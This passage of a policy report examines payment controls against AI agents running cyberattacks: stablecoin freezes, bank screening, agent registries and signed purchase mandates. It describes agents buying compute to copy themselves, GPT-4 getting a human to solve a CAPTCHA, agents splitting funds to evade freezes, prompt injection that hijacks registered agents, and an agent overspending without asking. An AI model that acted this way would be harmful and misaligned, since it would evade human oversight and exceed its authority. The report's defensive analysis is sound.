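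A rule's effect also depends on whether regulators enforce it. Egan and Heim note that the US law requiring banks to report large cash transactions had little effect between 1972 and 1985 because regulators didn't enforce it. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, both banks' reports and customers' attempts to avoid them rose sharply.

Cloud companies also worry that customers will leave for countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim warn that a US-only scheme could drive away the customers who care most about privacy and weaken US influence over the industry. They propose that the US persuade allies to adopt the same rules, threatening to withhold American chips as a last resort. The November rule shows that the US government is willing to use that threat, at least over China. The threat would be harder to use against a marketplace whose chips belong to hundreds of owners,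 many of whom bought them second-hand.

A hacker who moves to a foreign host because American ones ask for identification is inconvenienced and may get slower or less reliable service. But the move also puts the hacker's records out of easy reach of US investigators, who can get a court order for data at Amazon much faster than for data at a small company overseas.

The privacy objection is stronger for a universal check than for Egan and Heim's original scheme, which would have relied on company records and billing data that sellers already hold, without looking at the customer's work. A check on everyone would also identify journalists, dissidents and security researchers who have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. A seller could reduce the harm by having a specialist firm check a customer's identity document and then delete it, keeping only a record of the check.

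Deleting identity documents after checking them also makes the checks harder to cheat, because attackers can't steal the documents and reuse them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a supplier's system and might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. An attacker with a stolen photo of a real document doesn't need to invent a person, and the name on the document will match government records.

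## Which payments can be detected, blocked or frozen, and how fast?

An attacker who gets past the identity checks, or finds a seller that has none, still has to pay. Whether anyone can stop the payment depends on the payment system and the time available. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test lasted 15.4 hours, so a control that takes a week comes too late. Even if a bank gets the money back, nobody can take back compute the attacker has already used.

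### Cards and bank transfers

When a customer pays by card, the bank that issued the card sees the cardholder's name, the amount, and the seller's name and line of business, but usually not what the customer bought. It can decline the payment under its contract with the cardholder, without a court order.

Reversing a card payment is much slower. US law gives credit card holders 60 days after the statement to dispute a charge they didn't make, and limits their loss to $50. After a dispute, the bank usually takes the money back from the seller, which gives sellers a reason to watch for stolen cards. But if the attacker used their own card, nobody will dispute the charge.

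Each bank that handles a transfer can check it against sanctions lists and its own fraud rules before passing it on. A US wire transfer is normally final once the recipient's bank accepts it, so getting the money back requires that bank's cooperation or a court order.

An FBI team asks banks to hold money that fraud victims have just sent, and in 2024 it secured about two-thirds of the money in the cases it took up. Those cases began when a victim noticed and reported the loss. Instant payment systems leave less time to stop the money, because the recipient can spend it seconds after the sender approves the transfer.

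US financial firms also have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when a payment looks criminal. Banks generally have to report payments of $5,000 or more. They have 30 days from noticing the problem, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. A month of continuous GPT-6.2 Astra use would cost about $7,900, which is above the threshold, but the use needed for a single break-in would cost far less than $5,000. Filing a report doesn't stop the payment, and an investigator may not read it until long after the attack.

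### Cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange that holds a customer's coins in its own wallets can refuse a withdrawal immediately, much as a bank can. It can also compare the destination with lists of addresses that investigators have linked to crime. In the United States, exchanges must obey sanctions and court orders and report suspicious payments. Automated screening takes seconds, while a request from another company or a foreign police force can take days.

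Exchanges must also pass on details of the sender and recipient under the travel rule. In the United States, the rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The sender's bank or exchange must give the next firm handling the transfer the sender's name, address and account number, along with what it knows about the recipient. The European Union has applied its own version to cryptocurrency transfers of any size since the end of 2024.

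In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering the US threshold to $250 for cross-border transfers and clarifying that it covers cryptocurrency. FinCEN has withdrawn that plan, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A $168 purchase would have been below even the lower threshold. If an attacker pays a seller directly from a self-hosted wallet, there is no firm at the sending end to pass on the payer's details.

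### How a stablecoin issuer freezes an address

Most stablecoins run on a smart contract, and the issuer usually keeps some control over it. The method of freezing varies, but it generally works like this:

1. A victim, an exchange, the police or a court gives the issuer an address.
2. The issuer's staff check the request and decide whether to act.
3. The issuer signs an instruction that adds the address to a deny-list in the contract.
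4. From then on, the contract rejects any attempt to move tokens from that address.

The holder of frozen tokens still has the secret key and can see the tokens, but can't spend or redeem them. The issuer may also be able to "burn" the tokens, permanently removing them from circulation, and issue the same number to someone else. US courts regularly order issuers to do this and send the new tokens to a government wallet, according to FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from the Treasury's financial crime and sanctions offices.

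A freeze affects only one company's tokens at one address. If the same wallet holds bitcoin or another company's stablecoin, the attacker can still spend those.

The biggest freeze so far followed the theft of about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. The thieves took most of it in about 20 minutes, and two blockchain analysis companies blame North Korean hackers. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Three minutes later Circle, which issues USD Coin, froze $823 million.

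Tether froze more funds soon afterwards. The combined total reached $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026), and Tether's share was more than $1.5 billion, according to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026). For comparison, the US Justice Department's case against one money-laundering network in June 2025 involved $225 million in stablecoins, which the department called its largest seizure linked to cryptocurrency confidence scams.

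The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Neither has an issuer that can freeze it, but the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to move some of the stolen assets without the thieves' secret key. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports an estimate by the analysis company Elliptic that about 44 percent of the stolen money, including the assets Arbitrum moved, was out of the thieves' reach by early November.

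Frozen money doesn't automatically go back to its owner. Binance told CBS News that it had begun recovering assets and was working with police and issuers to freeze more (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*). It later obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Such an order can bind an exchange that receives the coins, but it can't make the Bitcoin network reject a payment.

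The 37 minutes show how quickly issuers can act once someone gives them an address. Binance knew immediately that its money was missing and could see where it had gone. But when an attacker buys GPU time, the buyer and seller are both satisfied, so neither reports the payment to Tether. Tether would have to learn about the address some other way, perhaps by tracing a ransom payment from an earlier victim.

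Criminals keep using stablecoins despite the freezes. FinCEN and OFAC cite estimates that most illegal activity on blockchains now involves stablecoins. Marino and Juels take their popularity with money launderers as a sign that freezing has its limits. That popularity also means that much criminal money is now in a form that a company can freeze, which wasn't true when criminals mostly used bitcoin.

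### What US law will require of issuers

Stablecoin issuers have frozen tokens for years, but the GENIUS Act of July 2025 makes this ability a condition of issuing them in the United States. Once the act takes effect on January 18, 2027, issuers must be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law. Issuers must also obey any lawful order to seize, freeze or burn their tokens, or to stop their transfer. The order must identify the tokens or account with reasonable precision, and FinCEN considers a wallet address sufficient.

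The proposed rule of April 2026 would apply these duties to transfers between third parties as well as to the issuer's own customers. An issuer typically sells its tokens to a small number of exchanges and other large firms, which resell them to everyone else. FinCEN and OFAC think most of the illegal activity takes place after that, so the duties would achieve little if they covered only the issuer's customers.

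Under the proposal, an issuer would have to act when a court order, a sanctions listing or another law required it to, but it wouldn't have to look for criminals itself or decide whether a stranger's transfer was illegal. Sanctions are the strictest of these requirements, because an issuer can be liable for dealing with a listed person even if it didn't know it was doing so.

An issuer would therefore have no duty to freeze the wallet of an AI agent with no operator until somebody found the address and got an order, though it could still act voluntarily. Tether and Circle probably did so in the Binance case, since 40 minutes is very little time for a court to issue an order.

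Issuers wouldn't have to report suspicious transfers between third parties either. FinCEN and OFAC considered requiring this but provisionally decided that the burden would outweigh the benefit. To comply, issuers would have to monitor their tokens worldwide, often without knowing who was paying whom or why. They might also report many harmless transfers to protect themselves from criticism, which would give investigators more reports to read but little useful information.

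The identity checks will probably be just as narrow. In June 2026, US agencies proposed that stablecoin issuers check only their direct customers, and provisionally rejected checking every holder as unworkable (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). These checks would miss an agent that uses only its own wallet.

The Treasury's August proposal would also extend liability under the Act to exchanges for what they sell, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*. Exchanges matter because Tether is based in El Salvador, and the Act lets them offer a foreign company's stablecoin to Americans only if the company can and will obey US freezing orders.

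The detailed freezing rules may take effect well after the GENIUS Act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finished its own rule in October 2026 but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate Treasury rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The April proposal for that rule would give issuers 12 months to comply after the final version is published, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). If the Treasury published the final rule in January 2027, it would take effect in January 2028.

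### Bitcoin and privacy coins

Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet. Computers on the network add a new batch of payments about every ten minutes. The owner of one of those computers can leave a payment out, but another owner will probably include it. A court can jail a person, but not an AI agent, for refusing to hand over the wallet's secret key.

Privacy coins such as Monero are designed to hide the sender, the recipient and the amount, so investigators can't simply follow the payments. But fewer sellers accept them, and many exchanges have stopped trading them. For both kinds of coin, the practical control is to get the compute seller, or the service exchanging the coins, to refuse the money.

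| Payment | Who can see it | Who can stop or reverse it | Legal basis | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The card network, the seller and the banks on both sides | Any of them can refuse; the card's issuer can reverse | Contracts, card network rules, consumer law, sanctions | Seconds to refuse; weeks or months to reverse |
| Bank transfer | Every bank that handles it | Any of those banks can refuse; a recall usually needs the recipient's bank | Contracts, AML rules, sanctions, court orders | Seconds to days to refuse; a recall may take weeks or fail |
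| Withdrawal from an exchange | The exchange, plus the public once coins move on a blockchain | The exchange, until the coins leave | Contracts, AML rules, sanctions, court orders | Seconds if the exchange notices; often days after an outside request |
| Stablecoin in a self-hosted wallet | Anyone, but without names | The issuer can freeze, and sometimes burn and reissue | Issuer's terms, sanctions, court orders | Under an hour at best, once the issuer knows the address |
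| Bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet | Anyone, but without names | Nobody, though a seller or exchange can turn the coins away | Sanctions and court orders against the seller or exchange | No freeze possible |
| Privacy coin in a self-hosted wallet | Mostly just the payer and recipient | Nobody, with the same exception | Sanctions and court orders against the seller or exchange | No freeze possible |

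### The race after the Bybit theft

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, shows how the race goes when the stolen currency has no issuer. On February 21, 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in Ethereum tokens. They laundered at least $160 million of it within 48 hours, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*:

share laundered in 48 hours = $160 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 11 percent

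By February 26 the Bybit hackers had moved over $400 million, or about 27 percent of the stolen funds. By March 3 they had moved all the stolen ether to new addresses and converted most of it to bitcoin, according to TRM Labs' *Bybit Hack Update*. The share converted to bitcoin had reached 86 percent by March 20, according to a statement by Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, cited in the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

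The FBI quickly named the group behind the theft, published addresses that held the money and urged exchanges and other services to block them. But one trading service, eXch, kept exchanging the stolen coins after Bybit asked it to stop, and earned hundreds of thousands of dollars. CSIS points out that a platform has little incentive to turn away money it profits from handling. The hackers also used THORChain, a decentralised service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another without a company in the middle.

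Investigators could still trace about two-thirds of the stolen money after it was laundered, but they couldn't freeze it. Two months after the theft, Zhou said that 68.57 percent was still traceable, 27.59 percent had "gone dark" and 3.84 percent was frozen, according to ForkLog.

In August 2026, nearly 18 months after the theft, Bybit (2026) said it had recovered about $48.4 million. More than 28 exchanges and custodians, which store coins for their customers, were holding another $30.5 million. The total, $78.9 million, was about 5 percent of the stolen money. Bybit had also won a US court injunction against moving the stolen assets it had identified.

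The difference between 5 percent at Bybit and 44 percent at Binance probably comes mostly from the type of currency. Much of the Binance money was in stablecoins. The Bybit hackers took ether and similar tokens, and quickly swapped the other tokens for ether.

Neither percentage is nearly high enough to stop a thief from buying compute. If exchanges had frozen 99 percent of the Bybit money, the remaining $15 million could still have rented 200 H100s for almost three years, at a total of $424,800 a month. A freeze that large would be a success for the victim, but it could leave the attacker with more compute than a HACCA is likely to need.

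Small sums are also easier to hide. Criminals use services called mixers, which pool many people's coins to obscure where each came from. TRM Labs estimated that a mixer typically handles from a few million dollars to perhaps $10 million a day. At that rate, a mixer would need at least 150 days to handle $1.5 billion, but it could handle a month's rent for 50 H100s in minutes.

An AI agent could leave even less time to freeze funds. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* argues that an agent could split money among dozens of addresses and move it between blockchains in seconds, before anyone noticed. Even the 37-minute freeze at Binance would be slow by comparison. TRM Labs sells software for tracing such payments, so it benefits if the problem seems urgent, but ordinary scripts can already do much of this.

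TRM Labs also thinks people should review important decisions such as freezes, but human review makes it hard to act as fast as an AI agent. One compromise would be an automatic hold that expires after a few hours unless a person confirms it. That would suit an exchange better than a stablecoin issuer, because an exchange knows its customers and can ask them for an explanation.

### Could a monitor recognise an attacker's purchases?

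A fast freeze is useful only if someone knows which payment to stop. After a theft, investigators can follow the stolen money, but a monitor would have to recognise the purchase itself to catch an attacker buying compute with money of unknown origin.

Possible signs of criminal use include a new customer renting servers from several companies on the same day, trying a series of different cards, or asking for far more GPUs than a business of that size should need. But startups also rent many GPUs at short notice, and companies that test their clients' security buy much the same things as criminals.

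Even a very good test would produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose a company has a million customers and 100 of them are attackers. Its test catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

true alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alerts that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent

Only about one in 106 flagged customers is an attacker. If an employee needs half an hour to investigate each alert, investigating them all takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. A large company could afford that. But if all the alerts arrived at once, about 330 people would have to work nonstop to clear them within the 15.4 hours of a Zero Energy break-in.

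The numbers are invented, and real attackers may be rarer. With 10 attackers instead of 100, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be correct. Even with 100 attackers, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, or one innocent customer in ten thousand, for half its alerts to be correct.

Screening is easier in a smaller group where attackers are more common. Suppose 1,000 of the customers are new and want at least 50 H100s, and 10 of these customers are attackers. On average, the same test gives 9.5 true alerts and 9.9 false ones, so about half the alerts are right. One employee can check them all in little more than a day. The company would miss the other 90 attackers, who buy less.

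### What happens to the people wrongly flagged

If the company froze every flagged account in the first example, it would freeze 9,999 innocent customers to stop 95 attackers. A student might lose an evening's work, but a small business that runs its website or payroll on the frozen servers could lose much more, and might not get a quick explanation. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, so bank staff may avoid giving any reason.

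Freezes can also lock innocent people out of their stablecoins. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the wallets issuers froze after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers. Someone who unknowingly accepts stolen tokens for a legitimate sale can have their address frozen. A bank customer whose account is frozen can complain to the bank and then to its regulator, but the holder of a self-hosted wallet may have no contract with the issuer.

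False alarms do less harm if the company asks flagged customers for an identity check instead of freezing their accounts. At Stripe's price of $1.50 per automated check, checking all 10,094 flagged customers would cost about $15,000. Most innocent customers would be back at work within minutes. Some attackers would give up or be caught reusing a document, though others would pass with a convincing forgery. The company could then freeze only accounts whose owners fail the check or that show stronger evidence of an attack.

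### Who has the evidence, and who may share it

One company rarely has enough evidence to be sure that a payment supports an AI-driven cyber operation. The bank knows who paid and how much, but not what the server did. The cloud company knows which chips the customer used and where the customer logged in from. The AI company can read the agent's requests, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model. The stablecoin issuer sees addresses and amounts, but usually not names. TRM Labs expects that investigators will need to combine wallet records, server logs and cloud records to investigate crimes by AI agents.

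Combining evidence from both companies would reduce false alarms more than improving one company's test. Suppose the cloud company runs its own test, with the same error rates, on the 10,094 customers that the bank flagged. It would flag about 90 of the 95 attackers and only about 100 of the 9,999 innocent customers. Nearly half the remaining alerts would then be right, up from fewer than one in a hundred. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a security tester might look suspicious to both companies.

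US law makes this kind of combination awkward. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial firms that register with FinCEN tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from being sued for it. Cloud and AI companies aren't financial firms, so they can't take part. A bank also can't tell a cloud company that it has filed a suspicious activity report about a shared customer, because even the report's existence is confidential by law.

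Information can move more freely in the other direction. US communications law generally lets a cloud company give another private company a customer's account records, but not the contents of messages. It can usually give the same records to the government only in response to a legal demand, with the customer's consent or in an emergency. European data protection law is stricter, and the cloud company's own privacy promises may be too.

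Companies of any kind can also share technical signs of an attack, such as the network address a hacker used. A bank that received such an address from a cloud company could check whether any of its customers had logged in from it, without the cloud company naming anyone. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies that shared these signs, as long as they removed personal details unrelated to the threat. The act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress at first revived it for only a few months.

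Congress could let cloud and AI companies join the information-sharing arrangement that banks already have. A bank, a cloud company and an AI company could then share information about the same customer during an attack. This would also spread suspicions about innocent people to more companies, and a customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose a bank account, a server and access to a model on the same day. A safer version would require each company to find its own evidence before closing an account, and give the customer a way to appeal.

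Sharing information across borders is even harder. CSIS lists the lack of ways to do this among the most serious obstacles to investigating cryptocurrency crime. An American bank may be able to warn another American bank the same day, but a warning about a server in another country may have to go through two police forces first.

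## Should AI agents that make payments be registered or limited?

Banks would raise fewer false alarms if they could see which payments came from an AI agent and what its owner had told it to buy. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Some proposals would therefore require agents to register before they can make payments, or limit how much they can spend.

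### The case for an off-switch

Peter Denton of the Bank of England's payments operations division made the case in September 2025 in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on Bank Underground. Staff give their own views on that blog, so the post isn't Bank policy.

Denton starts from the premise that no one can shut down an agent from a single place if it runs on several cloud services in several countries. Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the chips that companies use to train models. But a trained model can become much more capable later if someone gives it tools, and money may be one of the most useful. An agent with money can buy compute to copy itself, or hire people. In 2023 GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

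Denton argues that four properties make payments a good point of control. Payments are quantifiable, so a rule can set a limit in pounds or dollars. They are concentrated, because most pass through a small number of banks and networks. They are also detectable and excludable, so those firms can see a payment and refuse it. If agents come to rely on companies such as Visa and Stripe, cutting off the agents' access could serve as a "kill switch".

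He suggests five measures:

- Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
- Payment firms would manage more closely the software connections that agents use to reach them.
- Agent wallets would have caps on the number or value of payments, or limits on what the money could buy.
- Firms would flag unusual payments by agents and pass them to someone who could act.
- Authorities would prepare powers in advance to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

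People would keep their present freedom over their own money, while agents would have more restricted access. Authorities could relax the restrictions if fears about agents proved exaggerated, which Denton sees as an advantage. He leaves open whether central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority should be in charge.

The spending cap would do little without the register. If each agent wallet could spend $100 a day, an agent would need 36 wallets to rent fifty H100s, which cost $3,540 a day. A program can create that many self-hosted wallets almost instantly, so the cap matters only if each wallet has to belong to a different verified person. Even then, two wallets could pay for a break-in that costs $168 in a single day.

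Denton also writes that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. That may be true of an agent trying to run a business, but it is less true of agents that steal what they need. The French-speaking hacktivist's agents, for example, ran on stolen API keys.

### Checking the agent as well as the customer

The March 2026 report that introduced the term HACCA proposes something similar. Financial firms could let only certified or registered agents open accounts or make payments above a certain size, and could apply the same rule when an agent converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A standard identity check would establish only who deployed the agent. Firms would also have to establish whether anyone had tampered with it and whether it was still acting in its owner's interest.

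As with compute thresholds, an agent could stay under the limit by splitting a large bill into small payments. The firm would have to add up each agent's payments, so it would need a reliable way to tell which payments came from the same agent.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides these checks into five and calls them "Know Your Agent". The table applies them to a hypothetical agent that rents servers for a small software company.

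| Check | What the firm asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and who is legally responsible for it? | The software company |
| Capability | What can the agent do, and with which model and tools? | Rent servers and run programs on them |
| Authority | What may the agent do? | Spend up to $200 on GPU rental |
| Provenance | What led to this payment? | The owner's instruction and the seller's quote |
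| Recourse | Who can stop the agent or settle a dispute? | The owner or the card issuer |

Gong stresses that being able to do something doesn't mean an agent is authorized to do it. For example, an agent may be able to rent 200 GPUs but be authorized to rent only a few. Firms also need to repeat the checks, because an agent's owner can change its model or tools after it passes.

Checking an agent's capabilities would be the most useful safeguard against hacking agents, but probably also the easiest to cheat. No criminal will declare that an agent breaks into networks, and a bank is badly placed to test whether it can.

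### Buying server time with signed permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that its owner authorised a purchase. The proof is a set of digitally signed files called mandates. A digital signature shows which secret key approved a file and whether the file has changed since. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each mandate can be "open", which sets limits, or "closed", which approves one exact purchase.

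Suppose the owner of the software company wants an agent to rent GPUs overnight for no more than $200. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The owner describes the job. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for GPU rental and an open payment mandate for up to $200 on the company card.
2. A trusted screen shows the owner these limits. The owner approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. The mandates include the agent's public key, which stops other agents from using them. The owner can now go to bed.
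3. The agent chooses eight H100s for six hours at $2.95 an hour each, which comes to $141.60. The seller returns a signed copy of the order.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for exactly that order and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the firm that holds the card details. The firm checks that $141.60 is within the limit and issues a payment token for this order.
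6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller. The seller compares them with its order and the owner's limits, then requests payment.
7. The seller's payment processor checks that the token matches the order. If it does, the payment goes through, and the agent and the payment firms get a signed receipt.

If the order breaks one of the limits, the seller or the firm holding the card details can refuse it, or ask the owner to approve it in person.

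AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the trusted screen and all the checks must run on ordinary software with fixed rules, not on a language model. An agent might still try to use the same $200 permission at five sellers. AP2 forbids this, but a malicious agent would ignore the rule. The firm holding the card details is best placed to catch it, because all five payments would go through that firm.

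The payments company Eco points out that AP2 shows that someone gave permission but doesn't establish who the agent is. The card networks have schemes for identifying agents. Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they can use Agent Pay.

Both schemes use a signature system from the internet company Cloudflare, as Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*. For the same server rental, it would work as follows:

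1. The agent registers with the card network, which lists its public key in a directory. Anyone can use this key to check the agent's signatures.
2. When the agent visits the GPU seller's website, it signs each request and states whether it is browsing or paying.
3. Cloudflare, acting for the seller, looks up the key and checks the signature. It also checks that the request hasn't expired and isn't a copy of an earlier one.
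4. The seller decides what to do with registered agents, such as letting them past the filters that block other bots.

Working with Google, Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent, which gives sellers and card issuers cryptographic proof of what the customer authorised. When the customer isn't present, it gives the seller enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers.

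These systems are still new. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agent payments, found that AP2 had no widely adopted software in early 2026. Google's and Mastercard's systems have since gone to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog. In October, EMVCo, which sets technical standards for cards, was still developing a way for sellers, card issuers and networks to share what a customer had authorised (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

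### What regulators had asked for by late 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced in October 2026 that it would develop rules on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

The FCA followed this with guidance in November, which Albu (2026) describes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Under the guidance, financial firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create. The guidance leaves these decisions to each firm, so one bank could refuse all such payments while another accepted them.

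The European Union has addressed the question through its rules on proving who is paying. Customers often have to confirm an online payment in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. A payment that the seller starts under a standing permission, such as a monthly subscription, can skip this step. According to *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026), the EU Council's position on a new Payment Services Regulation would not allow this exception for an agent's purchase that the customer asked for. Payments under a standing permission that the customer gives directly to the seller would still qualify.

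That exception matters for compute, because large cloud companies usually store a customer's card and charge it later. An agent with access to the account can start servers all month without making a payment itself. The bank sees one charge from a familiar seller, so rules about payments by agents might never apply.

Existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, considers it unresolved who is responsible when an anonymous developer runs an agent on a decentralised network. Responsibility for an autonomous attacker could easily be unclear for the same reason.

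### Why would a malicious agent register?

A criminal's agent has no reason to identify itself, so registration can stop it only if sellers can recognise unregistered agents and refuse to sell to them.

Sellers currently have little obligation to refuse an agent's order. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, sellers must reject an order without a mandate only when both the seller and the agent's platform support the AP2 extension. An agent could say that it doesn't support AP2 and check out the ordinary way.

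A law could require every seller to refuse, but some would ignore it. Suppose 95 of 100 GPU sellers obeyed. An agent trying sellers in random order would need about 17 attempts on average to find a willing one, which might take a few minutes. But the other five might be too small to fill a large order.

Recognising an unregistered agent is harder still. A valid signature shows that an agent is registered, but a customer without one could be a human or an unregistered agent. Lohe and Allen note that websites used to identify bots by their network address and the name their software gave, and that both are easy to fake. Programmers also routinely use scripts to rent servers, so a compute seller that turned away all automated customers would lose much of its legitimate business.

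As Denton expects, the distinction between payments by people and payments by agents will also become less clear. If an owner taps "approve" on everything an agent suggests, it's hard to say who made the decision.

Some malicious agents might register anyway. Gong cites research that found many entries in an open agent registry on the Ethereum blockchain were placeholders rather than working agents. The card networks do verify agents, but a criminal could use a popular agent that its developer had honestly registered. An attacker could also hijack a respectable owner's registered agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads, and the agent's signature would still be valid.

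Denton replies to such objections that imperfect enforcement is enough if it goes through enough central points to make unwanted behaviour difficult, as anti-money-laundering rules already do. He adds that agents using cryptocurrency still need exchange points, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop a few large hubs. His argument is less convincing for compute, because an agent that receives stablecoins can pay some sellers directly, for example through x402, and the issuer can freeze the money only if it knows the address.

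Registration would also help sellers decide which customers to check. Suppose a seller has 10,000 automated customers, 10 of them malicious, and 9,000 of the honest ones register but none of the malicious ones do. The unregistered group then has 1,000 customers, of whom 1 percent are malicious, compared with 0.1 percent of all customers. The seller could ask only that group for identification.

The measures are most useful against an agent that starts out lawful and then goes wrong. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. If a company's agent began renting servers that nobody had requested, a $200 mandate would cap its spending, and the card issuer would know whom to call. The agent could create a new wallet, but it would still need money to put in it.

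Card networks could encourage sellers to demand mandates by making them pay for fraud on payments made without one. They did something similar in the United States in 2015, when they moved the cost of some counterfeit-card fraud onto sellers that couldn't read chip cards. This would help against attackers who use stolen cards, but not against those who use their own.

If sellers ran a basic identity check on every compute account, they wouldn't need to tell agents from people or scripts, so an attacker couldn't avoid the check just by leaving out a signature.

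### Privacy and the cost to lawful agents

Gong's provenance check requires a record of the owner's instructions and the agent's data sources and tools. That record could include a business's trade secrets or the medical questions that led a person to make a purchase.

AP2 limits what each firm learns. The agent must reveal only the owner's limits that are relevant to the purchase, and the checkout mandate goes to the seller, not to the payment firms. This protects the buyer, but the payment firms may not know that an agent is buying GPUs. Sellers want to know which consumer is behind an agent, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, but the consumer may prefer not to tell them.

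Help Net Security also notes that bot filters can block legitimate agents, but sellers have reason to keep those filters strict. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that transactions by malicious bots rose 25 percent in six months, and 40 percent in the United States. Visa offers its own protocol as a remedy, so it benefits if sellers are worried.

If sellers refused all unregistered agents, the card networks would gain a lot of power over who can use an agent. Visa and Mastercard each run their own directory, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* refers to "Visa-approved" agents. A hobbyist who builds an agent at home might need both companies' approval before the agent could buy anything by card. A public register with a right of appeal would be fairer, though it might be slower.

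Gong suggests matching the checks to the risk. A small payment to an approved supplier could go through automatically, while an unfamiliar seller or an unusual amount would require a person's approval. A serious anomaly would suspend the agent's permission to pay. Under this rule, the $141.60 server rental would go through automatically, but an order for 200 H100s would not. A $168 purchase of model access for a break-in would probably go through too, if the supplier was already on the approved list.

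## What happened when earlier cybercriminals lost access to payments?

Schemes for registering AI agents are too new to have a track record, but attempts to cut human cybercriminals off from payments go back to about 2010, with mixed results. Much of the early evidence comes from one circle of American researchers, who bought from criminals to find out which banks served them.

### Spam and the three banks

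In 2010 spam mostly advertised goods such as pills, fake watches and pirated software. Spammers worked on commission for sales programmes, which took the payments and arranged delivery. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months, visited the websites behind them and traced the sites to 45 programmes.

Then they went shopping. They tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card each time, and 76 payments were approved. The company that issued the cards could see which bank had collected the money for each seller. There were only 13 such banks, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam. (That is a share of emails, not of sales, which the researchers couldn't measure.)

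The banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A spammer could buy a new web address for under $1, or control of a thousand hacked computers in Western countries for about $200. The researchers couldn't find anyone who would provide a working card-payment account in less than five days. Over another four months of orders, they saw many programmes change banks, but only one new bank appeared.

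Brand owners soon tested the idea in practice:

1. The brand owner buys a counterfeit product from a website.
2. The card record identifies the seller's account and bank.
3. The brand owner complains to the card network.
4. The network tells the bank to act or face a fine.
5. The bank closes the account, usually within 30 days of the complaint.

A closed account could be expensive for the seller. Banks that accepted risky customers commonly held back 10 percent of sales for three to six months, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

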